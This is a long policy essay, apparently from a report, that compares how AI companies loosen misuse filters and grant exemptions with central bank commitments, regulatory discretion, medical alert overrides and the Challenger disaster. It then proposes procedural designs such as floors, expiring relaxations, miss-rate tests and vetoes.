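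More rigid promises are harder to reinterpret, but they can end in a crisis. Argentina set up its currency board in 1991, after inflation had passed 3,000% in 1989. By law, anyone could exchange one peso for one dollar, and only Congress could change the rate. Inflation fell to about 4% by 1994. Many people trusted the promise enough to borrow in dollars while earning pesos. When a recession came and Brazil devalued its currency, Argentina could not devalue or print money without breaking the promise, which would have ruined many of these borrowers.

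Argentina's authorities loosened the peg before they abandoned it. In June 2001 the government gave exporters a better exchange rate than everyone else, and Congress voted to add the euro to the peg later. Provinces that couldn't pay their workers issued small-denomination bonds that circulated as money, much as the seesaw effect would predict. These steps suggested that the peg was in danger, and savers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The government restricted withdrawals in December and ended the peg in January 2002. Within months the peso had lost more than two-thirds of its value against the dollar, and the economy shrank by about 11% that year.

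In 2015 the Swiss National Bank abandoned a commitment that it could still have kept. It had announced in September 2011 that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited foreign currency to prevent it. On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman called this floor a cornerstone of policy, and three days later the bank dropped it without warning. The euro briefly fell below 0.90 francs, and some currency brokers failed. The bank could hardly have given notice, because traders would have bought francs at the old price until the last minute. A central bank with a fixed exchange rate therefore has to sound certain about the rate until the day it abandons it.

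AI companies don't have that problem. If a company announced that it would relax a filter in six months, nobody could profit by acting first, so it can give notice and loosen the filter in stages. The Argentine problem applies better to them. A promise to pause development is almost no burden while the danger is far off but could become ruinous once the condition is met, and Anthropic rewrote its promise before that happened. Unlike Argentina's savers, people who had relied on Anthropic's promise had no deposits to withdraw, so the company bore less of the harm from changing it.

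The Federal Reserve has changed its commitments more openly. It adopted a 2% inflation target in 2012, and inflation usually ran slightly below it. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that after such a period it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time, but it gave no formula for how far above or for how long. It also stopped treating high employment as a reason, by itself, to raise interest rates. Inflation rose to about 7% in 2022, and in August 2025 the Federal Reserve removed both changes while keeping the 2% target.

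The Federal Reserve loosened its statement in 2020 and reversed the change after learning that high inflation was still possible. The harm done by the looser wording is hard to judge, because British inflation passed 11% in 2022 even though Britain had made no such change to its target. But outsiders could at least follow the argument. The Federal Reserve carried out both revisions through announced public reviews, its chair explained them in speeches, and the statement is short enough that anyone can compare the versions. AI frameworks are longer, and Zhu found that companies often failed to say in their own accounts whether a promise had become stronger or weaker.

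### The Bank of England's open letter

Britain uses a mild escape clause that requires the central bank to explain why it missed its inflation target. The government sets the target, currently 2%. If inflation rises above 3% or falls below 1%, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the chancellor, the finance minister. In it, the governor has to explain why inflation moved away from the target, what the Bank is doing about it and when inflation should return to the target. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor has to write again.

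The target stays in force throughout. A jump in oil prices, for instance, may push inflation to 4%, and forcing it back at once could cause needless unemployment, so the clause lets the Bank take longer as long as it defends the delay in public. The range works in both directions, so a governor also has to explain excessive strictness, as Mark Carney did in 2015 when inflation was close to zero.

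The letters have not been much of a punishment. Mervyn King sent the first in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%, and had written 14 by the time he left in 2013. Letters stop attracting attention when they arrive every three months, and the requirement to write them evidently didn't prevent the inflation of 2022.

The trigger is the more useful part of the design. The Office for National Statistics, a separate body, publishes the inflation figure, so the governor has no say in whether an explanation is due. Anthropic's promise to "track and report noteworthy changes" to its safeguards also requires an explanation, but the company decides which changes are noteworthy. A closer equivalent to the British clause would require a public letter whenever a classifier's miss rate or false positive rate, as measured by somebody outside the company, left a stated range.

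### What outsiders can measure

Most of the evidence on central banks exists because other people measure what they do.

| | Central bank | Misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The setting | Announced interest rate | Classifier threshold, usually secret |
| The result | Consumer prices, usually published monthly | Serious misuse, rare and partly hidden |
| Who measures the result | A statistical office | Mostly the company |
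| Who sets the goal | Usually a legislature or government | Mostly the company |

Most of the methods in this literature would fail here just because catastrophes are rare. If loosening a safeguard doubles the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year, the chance of ten years without one falls only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of which setting the company used. Rarity also weakens reputation as a check on the company, because reputation depends on outsiders noticing a breach. By contrast, even a one-point deviation in inflation becomes visible within months.

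Regular tests could fill part of this gap. The outside testers that a performance contract would need could also publish both error rates every month, much as a statistical office publishes a price index. The test requests would have to stay secret and change often, because a company that knew them could train its classifier to catch exactly those requests. Even then, the tests would cover only attacks that the testers had thought of, so they would be more informative about common misuse, such as fraudulent emails, than about a new route to a biological weapon.

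Central banks also answer to legislatures or voters, who can monitor them, assess their performance and revoke their powers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether people could ever govern a superintelligent authority, points out that delegation to such bodies works because of this oversight. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force a model off the market, so it has some power to revoke what AI companies are allowed to do. Monitoring and assessment are weaker, because officials depend heavily on what the company and a few testers tell them.

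The incentives also differ, because an AI company can win business by relaxing a filter, while a central bank doesn't compete for customers and its governor normally earns nothing extra when inflation rises. The closest counterpart to a central banker is therefore the company's safety officer, with the executives in the position of the politicians. Nixon could summon Burns, but he needed Congress to change the law that protected Burns. Executives can often change a safety officer's powers without asking anyone outside the company.

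## What happens elsewhere when staff can make exceptions

Staff who run a safeguard are more like recruiters, inspectors and doctors than central bank governors. They regularly have to decide whether a rule or warning should apply to a particular case, whereas governors make a few prominent decisions a year. Researchers have checked how such exceptions turned out, and the results are mixed.

### When staff know more than the rule

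Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants. The jobs were simple and repetitive, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and new workers soon left, which was a major problem for the firms. The test was an online questionnaire that gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score. Recruiters saw the scores but could still hire the people they preferred. The test was informative, since new workers stayed about 25% longer once a location had adopted it.

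Hoffman and colleagues compared 445 recruiters by how often they hired a lower-scoring applicant while a higher-scoring one from the same pool went without a job. These exceptions should lead to better hires if recruiters override the test only when an interview has revealed something important. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions open to them. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed 6% to 7% less time. In the six firms that supplied figures on hourly output, there was no sign that these workers made up for their shorter stays by being more productive.

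The data don't include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

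This is a comparison between recruiters, so it doesn't show that every recruiter should have lost the right to make exceptions. Some may have had valuable private information, and an interview may reveal more about candidates for skilled work. The recruiters also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Alex Frankel, who found conditions under which a firm should cap the number of exceptions. Such a cap is similar to the floor in the delegation model.

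Discretion did much better among pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules required, so its staff chose where to go. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what would happen if inspectors had less choice. The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants from 2009 to 2011, according to J-PAL's design summary of the same title. The researchers gave the regulator enough resources to bring 481 of the plants up to the required number of visits, but it had to assign the extra visits at random.

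Inspections of these plants more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the results. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

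The regulator achieved this with poor information about the plants, as Duflo and colleagues also found. Random visits use no information about the plants, and poor information can still be much better than none. The recruiters, by contrast, had to improve on a test that already predicted fairly well who would stay. How useful staff discretion is therefore depends on how good the rule replacing it would be.

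The inspectors also had an unusually safe kind of discretion. They chose which plants to inspect, while the legal limit on emissions stayed the same for every plant (although a plant that nobody inspects can ignore the limit). The equivalent at an AI company would be to let analysts choose which accounts to investigate without letting them change a classifier's threshold.

### When staff are close to the people who want leniency

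American banks with a state charter answer to both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Because the turns follow a schedule, neither supervisor should be more likely than the other to examine a bank when it is doing badly.

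*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was largest in the ratings of management, which probably leave the most room for judgement.

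State supervisors became more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state supervisors care more about local jobs and lending. Leniency was also greater in states that spent less on training examiners or had fewer experienced ones. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of working for them later, and states whose examiners more often moved to the financial industry were stricter. Officials evidently can be biased towards leniency without being corrupt, and sympathy for people nearby who would suffer from a strict decision may be enough.

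CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected to an early draft because state and federal examiners coordinate closely, so a rating often can't be attributed to one side. But coordination doesn't explain the gap between state and federal ratings very well, because supervisors who consult each other should give more similar ratings. The gap also remained when the researchers left out the larger banks that both sides often examine jointly. American Banker's article *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports another complaint, that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System.

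CSBS made a better point when it argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. Ratings alone can't settle which supervisor was right, but the banks' later performance offers some evidence. A bank was 40% more likely to get into severe trouble when the gap between its harsher federal ratings and its state ratings was one standard deviation wider. Banks also didn't lend less under federal supervision, at least in the short run. Both findings suggest that state supervisors were too lenient, although the researchers caution against a causal reading, and the published abstract says only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation.

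Another experiment in Gujarat made auditors less dependent on the factories they judged. Factories there had to submit pollution audits, and each factory paid its own auditor. According to 3ie (2019), which publishes evaluations of development programmes, some of these auditors systematically underreported pollution, and their readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, double-checked their work and rewarded accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors centrally.

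### When most warnings are false alarms

Hospital software warns doctors about prescriptions that look dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another that interacts badly with it. Doctors can usually dismiss the warning, and very often do. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates ranging from 46% to 96%.

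Doctors had good reason to dismiss many of these alerts. They often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that they would monitor the patient. Some studies checked these decisions, usually by having pharmacists or doctors go through the records. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The figure was never below 63% for allergy alerts, but it ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Some of this variation may be because each study set its own criteria.

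*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care practices. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them, in a system that had already removed many unimportant alerts. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts. Even in this group, 68% of the overrides examined were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

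Override rates were higher in two Saudi hospitals where alerts were far more frequent. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts and recorded no reason for 38%. Probably no one could think carefully about three warnings per prescription.

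An override rate can't distinguish good judgement from inattention. Suppose that a system issues 1,000 alerts, of which 50 warn of a real danger.

| Invented case | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Real dangers heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who judges every alert correctly | 95% | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Doctor who dismisses 95% without reading them | 95% | 95% | 2 or 3 of 50 |

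Both doctors override 95% of the alerts, and a reviewer would find nearly all of each doctor's overrides appropriate. They differ only in how many of the real dangers they heeded, so to tell them apart a researcher has to start from the dangerous prescriptions instead of the overrides. Only 5 of the 23 studies in the review looked at harm, and all 5 found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

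Hospitals can also make an alert a hard stop, which the doctor can't dismiss. Poly and colleagues think hard stops may prevent bad overrides if hospitals introduce them carefully. In the invented case, a hard stop would catch all 50 dangerous prescriptions but also block 950 sound ones.

If an AI company's staff keep exempting customers from a classifier, the classifier may likewise be bad, in which case the company should retrain it instead of forbidding the exemptions. A classifier that flags many harmless conversations may also tire its reviewers. A reviewer who has cleared several hundred of them in a row is likely to read the next conversation less carefully.

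### When each exception becomes the new standard

All of these studies treat exceptions as separate decisions. Erosion requires that one exception makes the next one easier. The best-known account of such a process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had found the rings damaged after earlier flights. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the engineers worked out what had gone wrong each time and fixed it. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In the hours before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that cold weather could affect the seals, but they didn't have enough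 data to persuade the managers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and everyone comes to regard the departure as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) argued that NASA had made a disastrous mistake without anybody setting out to break the rules. This contradicted the official inquiry and the press, which had blamed managers for knowingly overriding the engineers to keep to a schedule. Different groups held different parts of the relevant knowledge, and people had become used to explaining away unwelcome test results. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, describes how "a no-go below 53°F" turned into "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness", which expressed the same worry without giving a temperature at which to stop a launch.

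Some people who know the case well put more weight on misconduct. Allan McDonald, Morton Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, had supported the recommendation not to launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* summarises his memoir, which reported that some NASA and company staff were untruthful in the days and months after the disaster. Because this happened afterwards, it doesn't contradict Vaughan's explanation of the launch. A claim more damaging to that explanation is that the company's senior managers worried about how refusing to launch would affect their bid for a new booster contract. If so, ordinary commercial pressure explains part of what Vaughan attributes to habit. The case is also famous because it ended in disaster. Many organisations tolerate small anomalies for years without harm, so Challenger can show how drift works but not how often it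 happens.

The shuttle's safe returns were weak evidence of safety, as accident-free years are wherever disasters are rare. Even if each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the programme would have had a 38% chance of safely completing the 24 missions before Challenger's last one.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose staff may relax a filter if the new version misses at most 10% more harmful requests than the current one. If the filter missed 1% of harmful requests at launch, it would miss about 2.6% after ten changes at that limit, even though every change passed the test. If staff had to compare each new version with the launch version, they could make the first of these changes but not the second. Such drift can happen without bad intentions, and a careful review of each change on its own wouldn't catch it.

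### When the law decides for the supervisor

The United States tried to take some discretion away from bank supervisors after a wave of bank failures in the 1980s. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by the audit agency of Congress, found that supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks, which often left the banks' problems unresolved. In 37 of the 72 cases the auditors examined, supervisors should have taken stronger measures. In testimony that March, GAO proposed a "tripwire" system that would force supervisors to act once a bank met specific conditions.

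Congress passed such a law the same year. Its rules for prompt corrective action require supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, even if they sympathise with the bank. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are at risk.

The results were disappointing. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), more than 300 banks and similar institutions had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. The auditors also found, as American Banker reported, that the fund's losses were not much lower on failed banks that had gone through the process than on those that hadn't. This comparison leaves out any banks that recovered because supervisors had to step in or that kept more capital to avoid the triggers, so the law may have done more good than the figures suggest.

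A trigger based on capital may come too late to save a bank, because problems usually appear in a bank's loans, earnings or management before they reduce its capital. Congress tied the compulsory response to capital even though GAO, its own auditor, had already called capital a lagging indicator in 1991. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider other triggers, and it was still arguing for them after the failures of 2023. It suggested that they might cover interest rate risk, a concentration of similar assets or poor management.

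Supervisors kept their discretion over banks above the capital thresholds, and this also worked badly in 2023. Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) describes how the Federal Reserve downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and began work in August on an enforcement action that was still unfinished when the bank failed the following March. The federal supervisor of Signature Bank did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed. Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024) adds that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for recommending stronger action, which may have contributed to the delay.

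An AI company could make the same mistake with a rule that tightens a filter only after confirmed misuse. Confirmed misuse is easy to specify, but like falling capital, it comes after the damage. How often outside testers get past the filter would be an earlier signal, though it is easier to dispute.

### Which decisions AI staff are well placed to make

No published study appears to compare individual decisions by AI safeguards staff with what happened afterwards. Evidence from other fields suggests asking whether staff know something that a rule would miss, whether they soon find out about their errors, and how close they are to the people who want leniency. The answers vary by decision, roughly as follows.

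| Decision | Private information | Feedback on errors | Pressure for leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which accounts to investigate | Good, from patterns in the logs | Fairly quick if the investigation finds something | Little |
| Whether to unblock everyday medical questions | Good, from reading blocked requests | Quick for wrongly blocked requests | Many users |
| Whether to exempt a large customer | Mixed, since much of it comes from the customer | Slow | The customer and colleagues in sales |
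| Where to set the threshold on a weapons filter | Little about real attackers | Almost none on misses | Users, and managers who want growth |

Choosing accounts to investigate most closely resembles the Gujarat inspections, and staff probably do it better than any formula would. They are also fairly well placed to sort everyday medical questions, where an occasional mistake is unlikely to do serious harm.

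Exemptions put staff in a position more like that of the state bank supervisors. Customers can describe exactly how a refusal will hurt them, but nobody can speak for the unknown people whom a misused exemption might hurt. Even honest staff can give too much weight to the customer. Pressure can also come from the other side, as it did when the US government objected to Fable 5's safeguards, but a government doesn't track every request for an exemption.

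The threshold on a weapons filter meets none of the three conditions well. Each month without an incident can seem to confirm that the last relaxation was safe, just as each shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm that the O-rings were safe. Staff do have some private information, mainly about new jailbreaks, but it is usually a reason to tighten the filter.

An AI company could test part of this on its own staff. Hoffman and colleagues point out that their method needs only data that many firms already have. The company could compare how often employees grant exemptions to similar customers, then check whose customers it later caught misusing the model. If the employees who granted the most exemptions also had the most misuse per customer, they were probably too lenient rather than better informed. The comparison would work for common kinds of misuse such as fraud, but not for biological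 weapons, where there would be far too few cases.

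## Commitments a company can build into its own procedures

Staff who run a weapons filter are poorly placed to decide how strict it should be, but someone in the company has to. The company can settle in advance who decides, how quickly they can act and what evidence they need. AI companies already use parts of most of the designs below, but seldom for the everyday filter changes where a gradual loosening of safeguards would begin.

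### Keeping complaints away from the controls

In the simplest design, the support staff who answer complaints can't change safeguards. They log each complaint, and a team that never deals with customers decides whether to move the threshold. That team sees statistics and anonymous samples. This works against present bias, because the people deciding get no relief from giving in. It also works against a soft budget constraint, because customers gain nothing by finding the right person to plead with.

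The Codex resets show how such a separation can fail, because customers could bypass the support staff and appeal to the head of the product.

A team that never speaks to blocked users loses information. For example, it may not learn that the filter confuses a doctor's questions about lab results with requests for laboratory recipes. Giving the team a random sample of blocked requests every week, along with the latest results from people paid to attack the filter, can help it see both the harmless requests the filter blocks and the harmful ones it lets through.

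Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fully separates these roles at the top. Under Anthropic's policy, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts, approves deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic does separate the reporting of breaches. Employees can report a breach anonymously, and they can choose to report it to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

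### Tightening at once and loosening slowly

Under an asymmetric rule, a single engineer can tighten a filter immediately, but loosening it requires a waiting period and a second person's approval. The wait counters present bias. The second approval would stop a lone employee like the one who changed Grok's instructions, but only if the software enforces it, since xAI already required a review and someone bypassed it.

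A second approver helps most when independent of the first. Suppose each of two approvers would approve one bad relaxation in five. If they judge independently, both will approve only one in 25. If the same boss or sales target sways both, the figure could be close to one in five.

The delay keeps harmless requests blocked. If a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 of them a day, a two-week wait means 140,000 wrongly blocked requests. If the wait lets staff catch a serious mistake one time in 40, it is worthwhile only if such a mistake would do more harm than 5.6 million wrongly blocked requests. Mistakenly loosening a weapons filter could plausibly do that much harm, but mistakenly loosening a filter that stops questions about rashes probably wouldn't. Staff may also hesitate to tighten a filter if a false alarm takes two weeks to undo. A company could avoid this by letting an emergency tightening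 lapse after a few days unless somebody confirms it.

OpenAI applies this asymmetry to whole models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Stopping a model is much quicker. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, and OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output from its most capable research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

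The reviews have already delayed OpenAI. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. But the reviews take place when a model moves between stages. A released model stays in the last stage when staff relax one of its filters, so this wouldn't trigger a review unless another internal rule required one.

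### A test that a looser filter has to pass

A company could also require evidence before any loosening. Staff would run the old and new filters on the same harmful requests, and the new filter could replace the old one only if it missed less than a stated share of them. This test would expose a loosening that staff had presented as a recalibration. Outsiders couldn't rule out that this had happened with Fable 5's biology update.

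The test has to be large. If a filter catches all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes about 300 requests without a miss, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A filter that misses 2% of harmful requests still has a 13% chance of catching 100 in a row by luck. If engineers build ten such filters and test each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 76%. The company therefore needs to retest the version that passes on new requests, and to have people attack it with methods adapted to it.

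OpenAI does some of this for new models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra describes new rounds of automated attacks and regression tests, which check that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Repeating old attacks helps prevent safeguards from gradually weakening, because the tests would show if a model became vulnerable to them again. The overview gives no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

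A safety case would put more of the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. It is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, and other safety-critical industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before any of its frontier reinforcement learning runs continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. These guidelines cover training, but a company could apply the same principle to filters, so that a filter would stay unchanged if evidence were lacking.

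This can be too strict. Evidence about a filter might accumulate as slowly as Anthropic's evidence about its models did, which would put growing pressure on the people who judge it, much as Karnofsky described.

### A floor under the filter

A company can set a floor for a filter, a minimum that only someone more senior can change, and let staff adjust the filter freely above it. Anthropic has a floor for its chemical and biological weapons filters. Its policy commits it to classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it switched on in May 2025 as part of its stronger protections. Because the minimum is tied to those original filters, a series of small changes can't lower it.

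The policy doesn't say how to compare the robustness of two classifiers, and it warns that the specifics of the protections may change. The floor is also far below some of the filters now in use, so staff could presumably reverse most of the broadening that came with Fable 5 without reaching that floor.

Since a fixed floor weakens as models improve, the company may do better to define the floor by results. For example, it could require that skilled testers need at least 100 hours to get seriously useful help with a weapon from the current model. A more capable model would then need a stronger filter to meet the same standard. This testing is expensive, and the company would have to repeat it for every major release.

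### Counting from the original baseline

Suppose that testers need 100 hours to defeat a filter at launch, and that staff may weaken it without senior review as long as each change is smaller than 10%. They make ten cuts of 5% each. Testers can then defeat the filter in about 60 hours (100 × 0.95¹⁰), although each cut was within the limit. If the limit applies instead to the total reduction since launch, staff can make two cuts, which leave 90.25 hours, but a third would leave 85.7 and require a review.

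This is probably the easiest of the designs to run, since the company only has to keep its launch figures and an old test set. Choosing the baseline is harder. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's hacking filter three weeks after launch, so a rule that measured from launch would let staff undo that tightening without review. Measuring from the strictest setting the filter has had would prevent this, but every emergency tightening would then permanently raise the standard, which would discourage staff from tightening. A company could instead ask someone outside the team to decide, a month or two after each tightening, whether it should become the new baseline.

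Anthropic's policy defines its floor relative to the original classifiers, but each Risk Report covers noteworthy changes since the previous report. If a filter became 5% weaker from each report to the next, the changes might never count as noteworthy. With a report every three to six months, ten such cuts would take two and a half to five years. Printing the launch figures beside the current ones would make the trend visible.

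### Relaxations that expire

Staff sometimes relax a safeguard for a good but temporary reason, such as an emergency or a customer's short project. If the relaxation has an expiry date, the safeguard returns to its earlier setting unless somebody renews the relaxation.

A 90-day limit would have helped with the biology classifiers that Anthropic left off on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, because someone would have had to decide by August 2025 whether to leave them off. A floor alone might not have helped, because the classifiers were still as robust as before on the traffic where they ran.

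Renewals take work and can become a formality. A company with 200 exemptions that each last 90 days has to decide roughly 16 renewals a week. Customers who have built a product around an exemption would also worry every quarter about losing it and would lobby before each deadline.

Companies already use expiry dates, but mostly for purposes other than loosening safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to require a justification and an employee's approval each time. The same controls would suit changes to a filter. OpenAI's extra checks on suspicious accounts and its temporary suspensions also expire, but those are restrictions, and this design needs the loosened safeguards to expire.

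### Who can refuse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release, but OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, which suggests that the officer can refuse. But the policy doesn't specify what happens when the two disagree, and it doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. The review gives the Trust a second opinion, but the Trust can veto a release only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

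Unlike the other designs, a veto can restrain executives as well as their staff. But a board that had to approve every threshold change would soon approve them by habit, so a company would do better to save the veto for changes that cross the floor or fail the miss-rate test. The vetoes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe cover releases and reports, and neither company mentions a veto over loosening a filter on a model that is already public.

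### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an escape clause that applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company could now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

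To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the situation, judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, its leadership would make the final decision.

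Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had acknowledged an adjustment. The other conditions depend mostly on OpenAI's assessment of itself and of a competitor whose safeguards it can test only from outside.

The promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on some scale and a rival's scored 40, OpenAI could go down to 41 but no further. Two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering each other's standards, because neither may go below the other. Still, the least careful developer in the market would set the limit for both. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent most of that fall, but it is weakest once a dangerous system is already public, because each additional system then seems to add little risk. Five companies could loosen their safeguards in turn, each using that reasoning.

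OpenAI was still rating new models under the framework in November 2026, so the clause is probably still in force. It may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. The company doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, and using it without announcing it would break one of the clause's conditions.

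### Verified access and its growing membership

Verified access sets a rule for who qualifies for an exception. This relieves pressure from experts with a legitimate need, who may otherwise campaign for a weaker filter for everybody.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of this kind in February. It explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from an owner who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to attack it. Since the wording doesn't reveal the purpose, OpenAI checks the person making the request. The most permissive access was by invitation only, and members still had to follow usage policies that forbid stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

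By August, OpenAI was offering such access through a two-tier programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes Daybreak Blue as general-purpose models without the system-level hacking filters, and Daybreak Red as models that OpenAI trained specially for security research. Members go through identity checks and monitoring, accept limits on use and sign legal attestations. Since 1 September, every individual account has also needed a hardware security key.

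OpenAI measures how often each model completes advanced hacking requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, presumably because Sol's training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI has relaxed that safeguard too for members of the Red tier, who get a model trained to refuse less. Conversely, GPT‑6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

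Anthropic's counterpart for biology is its Life Sciences Verification Program. Professional researchers gained little from the August update to Fable 5's biology filter, so verification is the natural route for them. Anthropic's policy lists exemptions for trusted users among the protections the company will maintain. Its 2024 plan for tiered access set two tests for partners, overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. Both tests leave plenty of room for judgement, as does the decision about how many partners to admit.

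A rule about who qualifies for access doesn't stop that group from growing, and OpenAI's programme has grown in several ways. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could build the models into security products and use them in work for clients. OpenAI verifies these companies, but their customers may benefit from the access too. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* promised more access for public-sector defenders, from federal agencies to tribal governments. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page invites applications and advertises $1 billion in credits.

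The models have also become more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November, introduces a model that finds flaws and confirms that they can be exploited. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical, one level above that of the previous specialist model. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a few approved customers would get it at first. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI intends to extend access to everyone in Daybreak Red.

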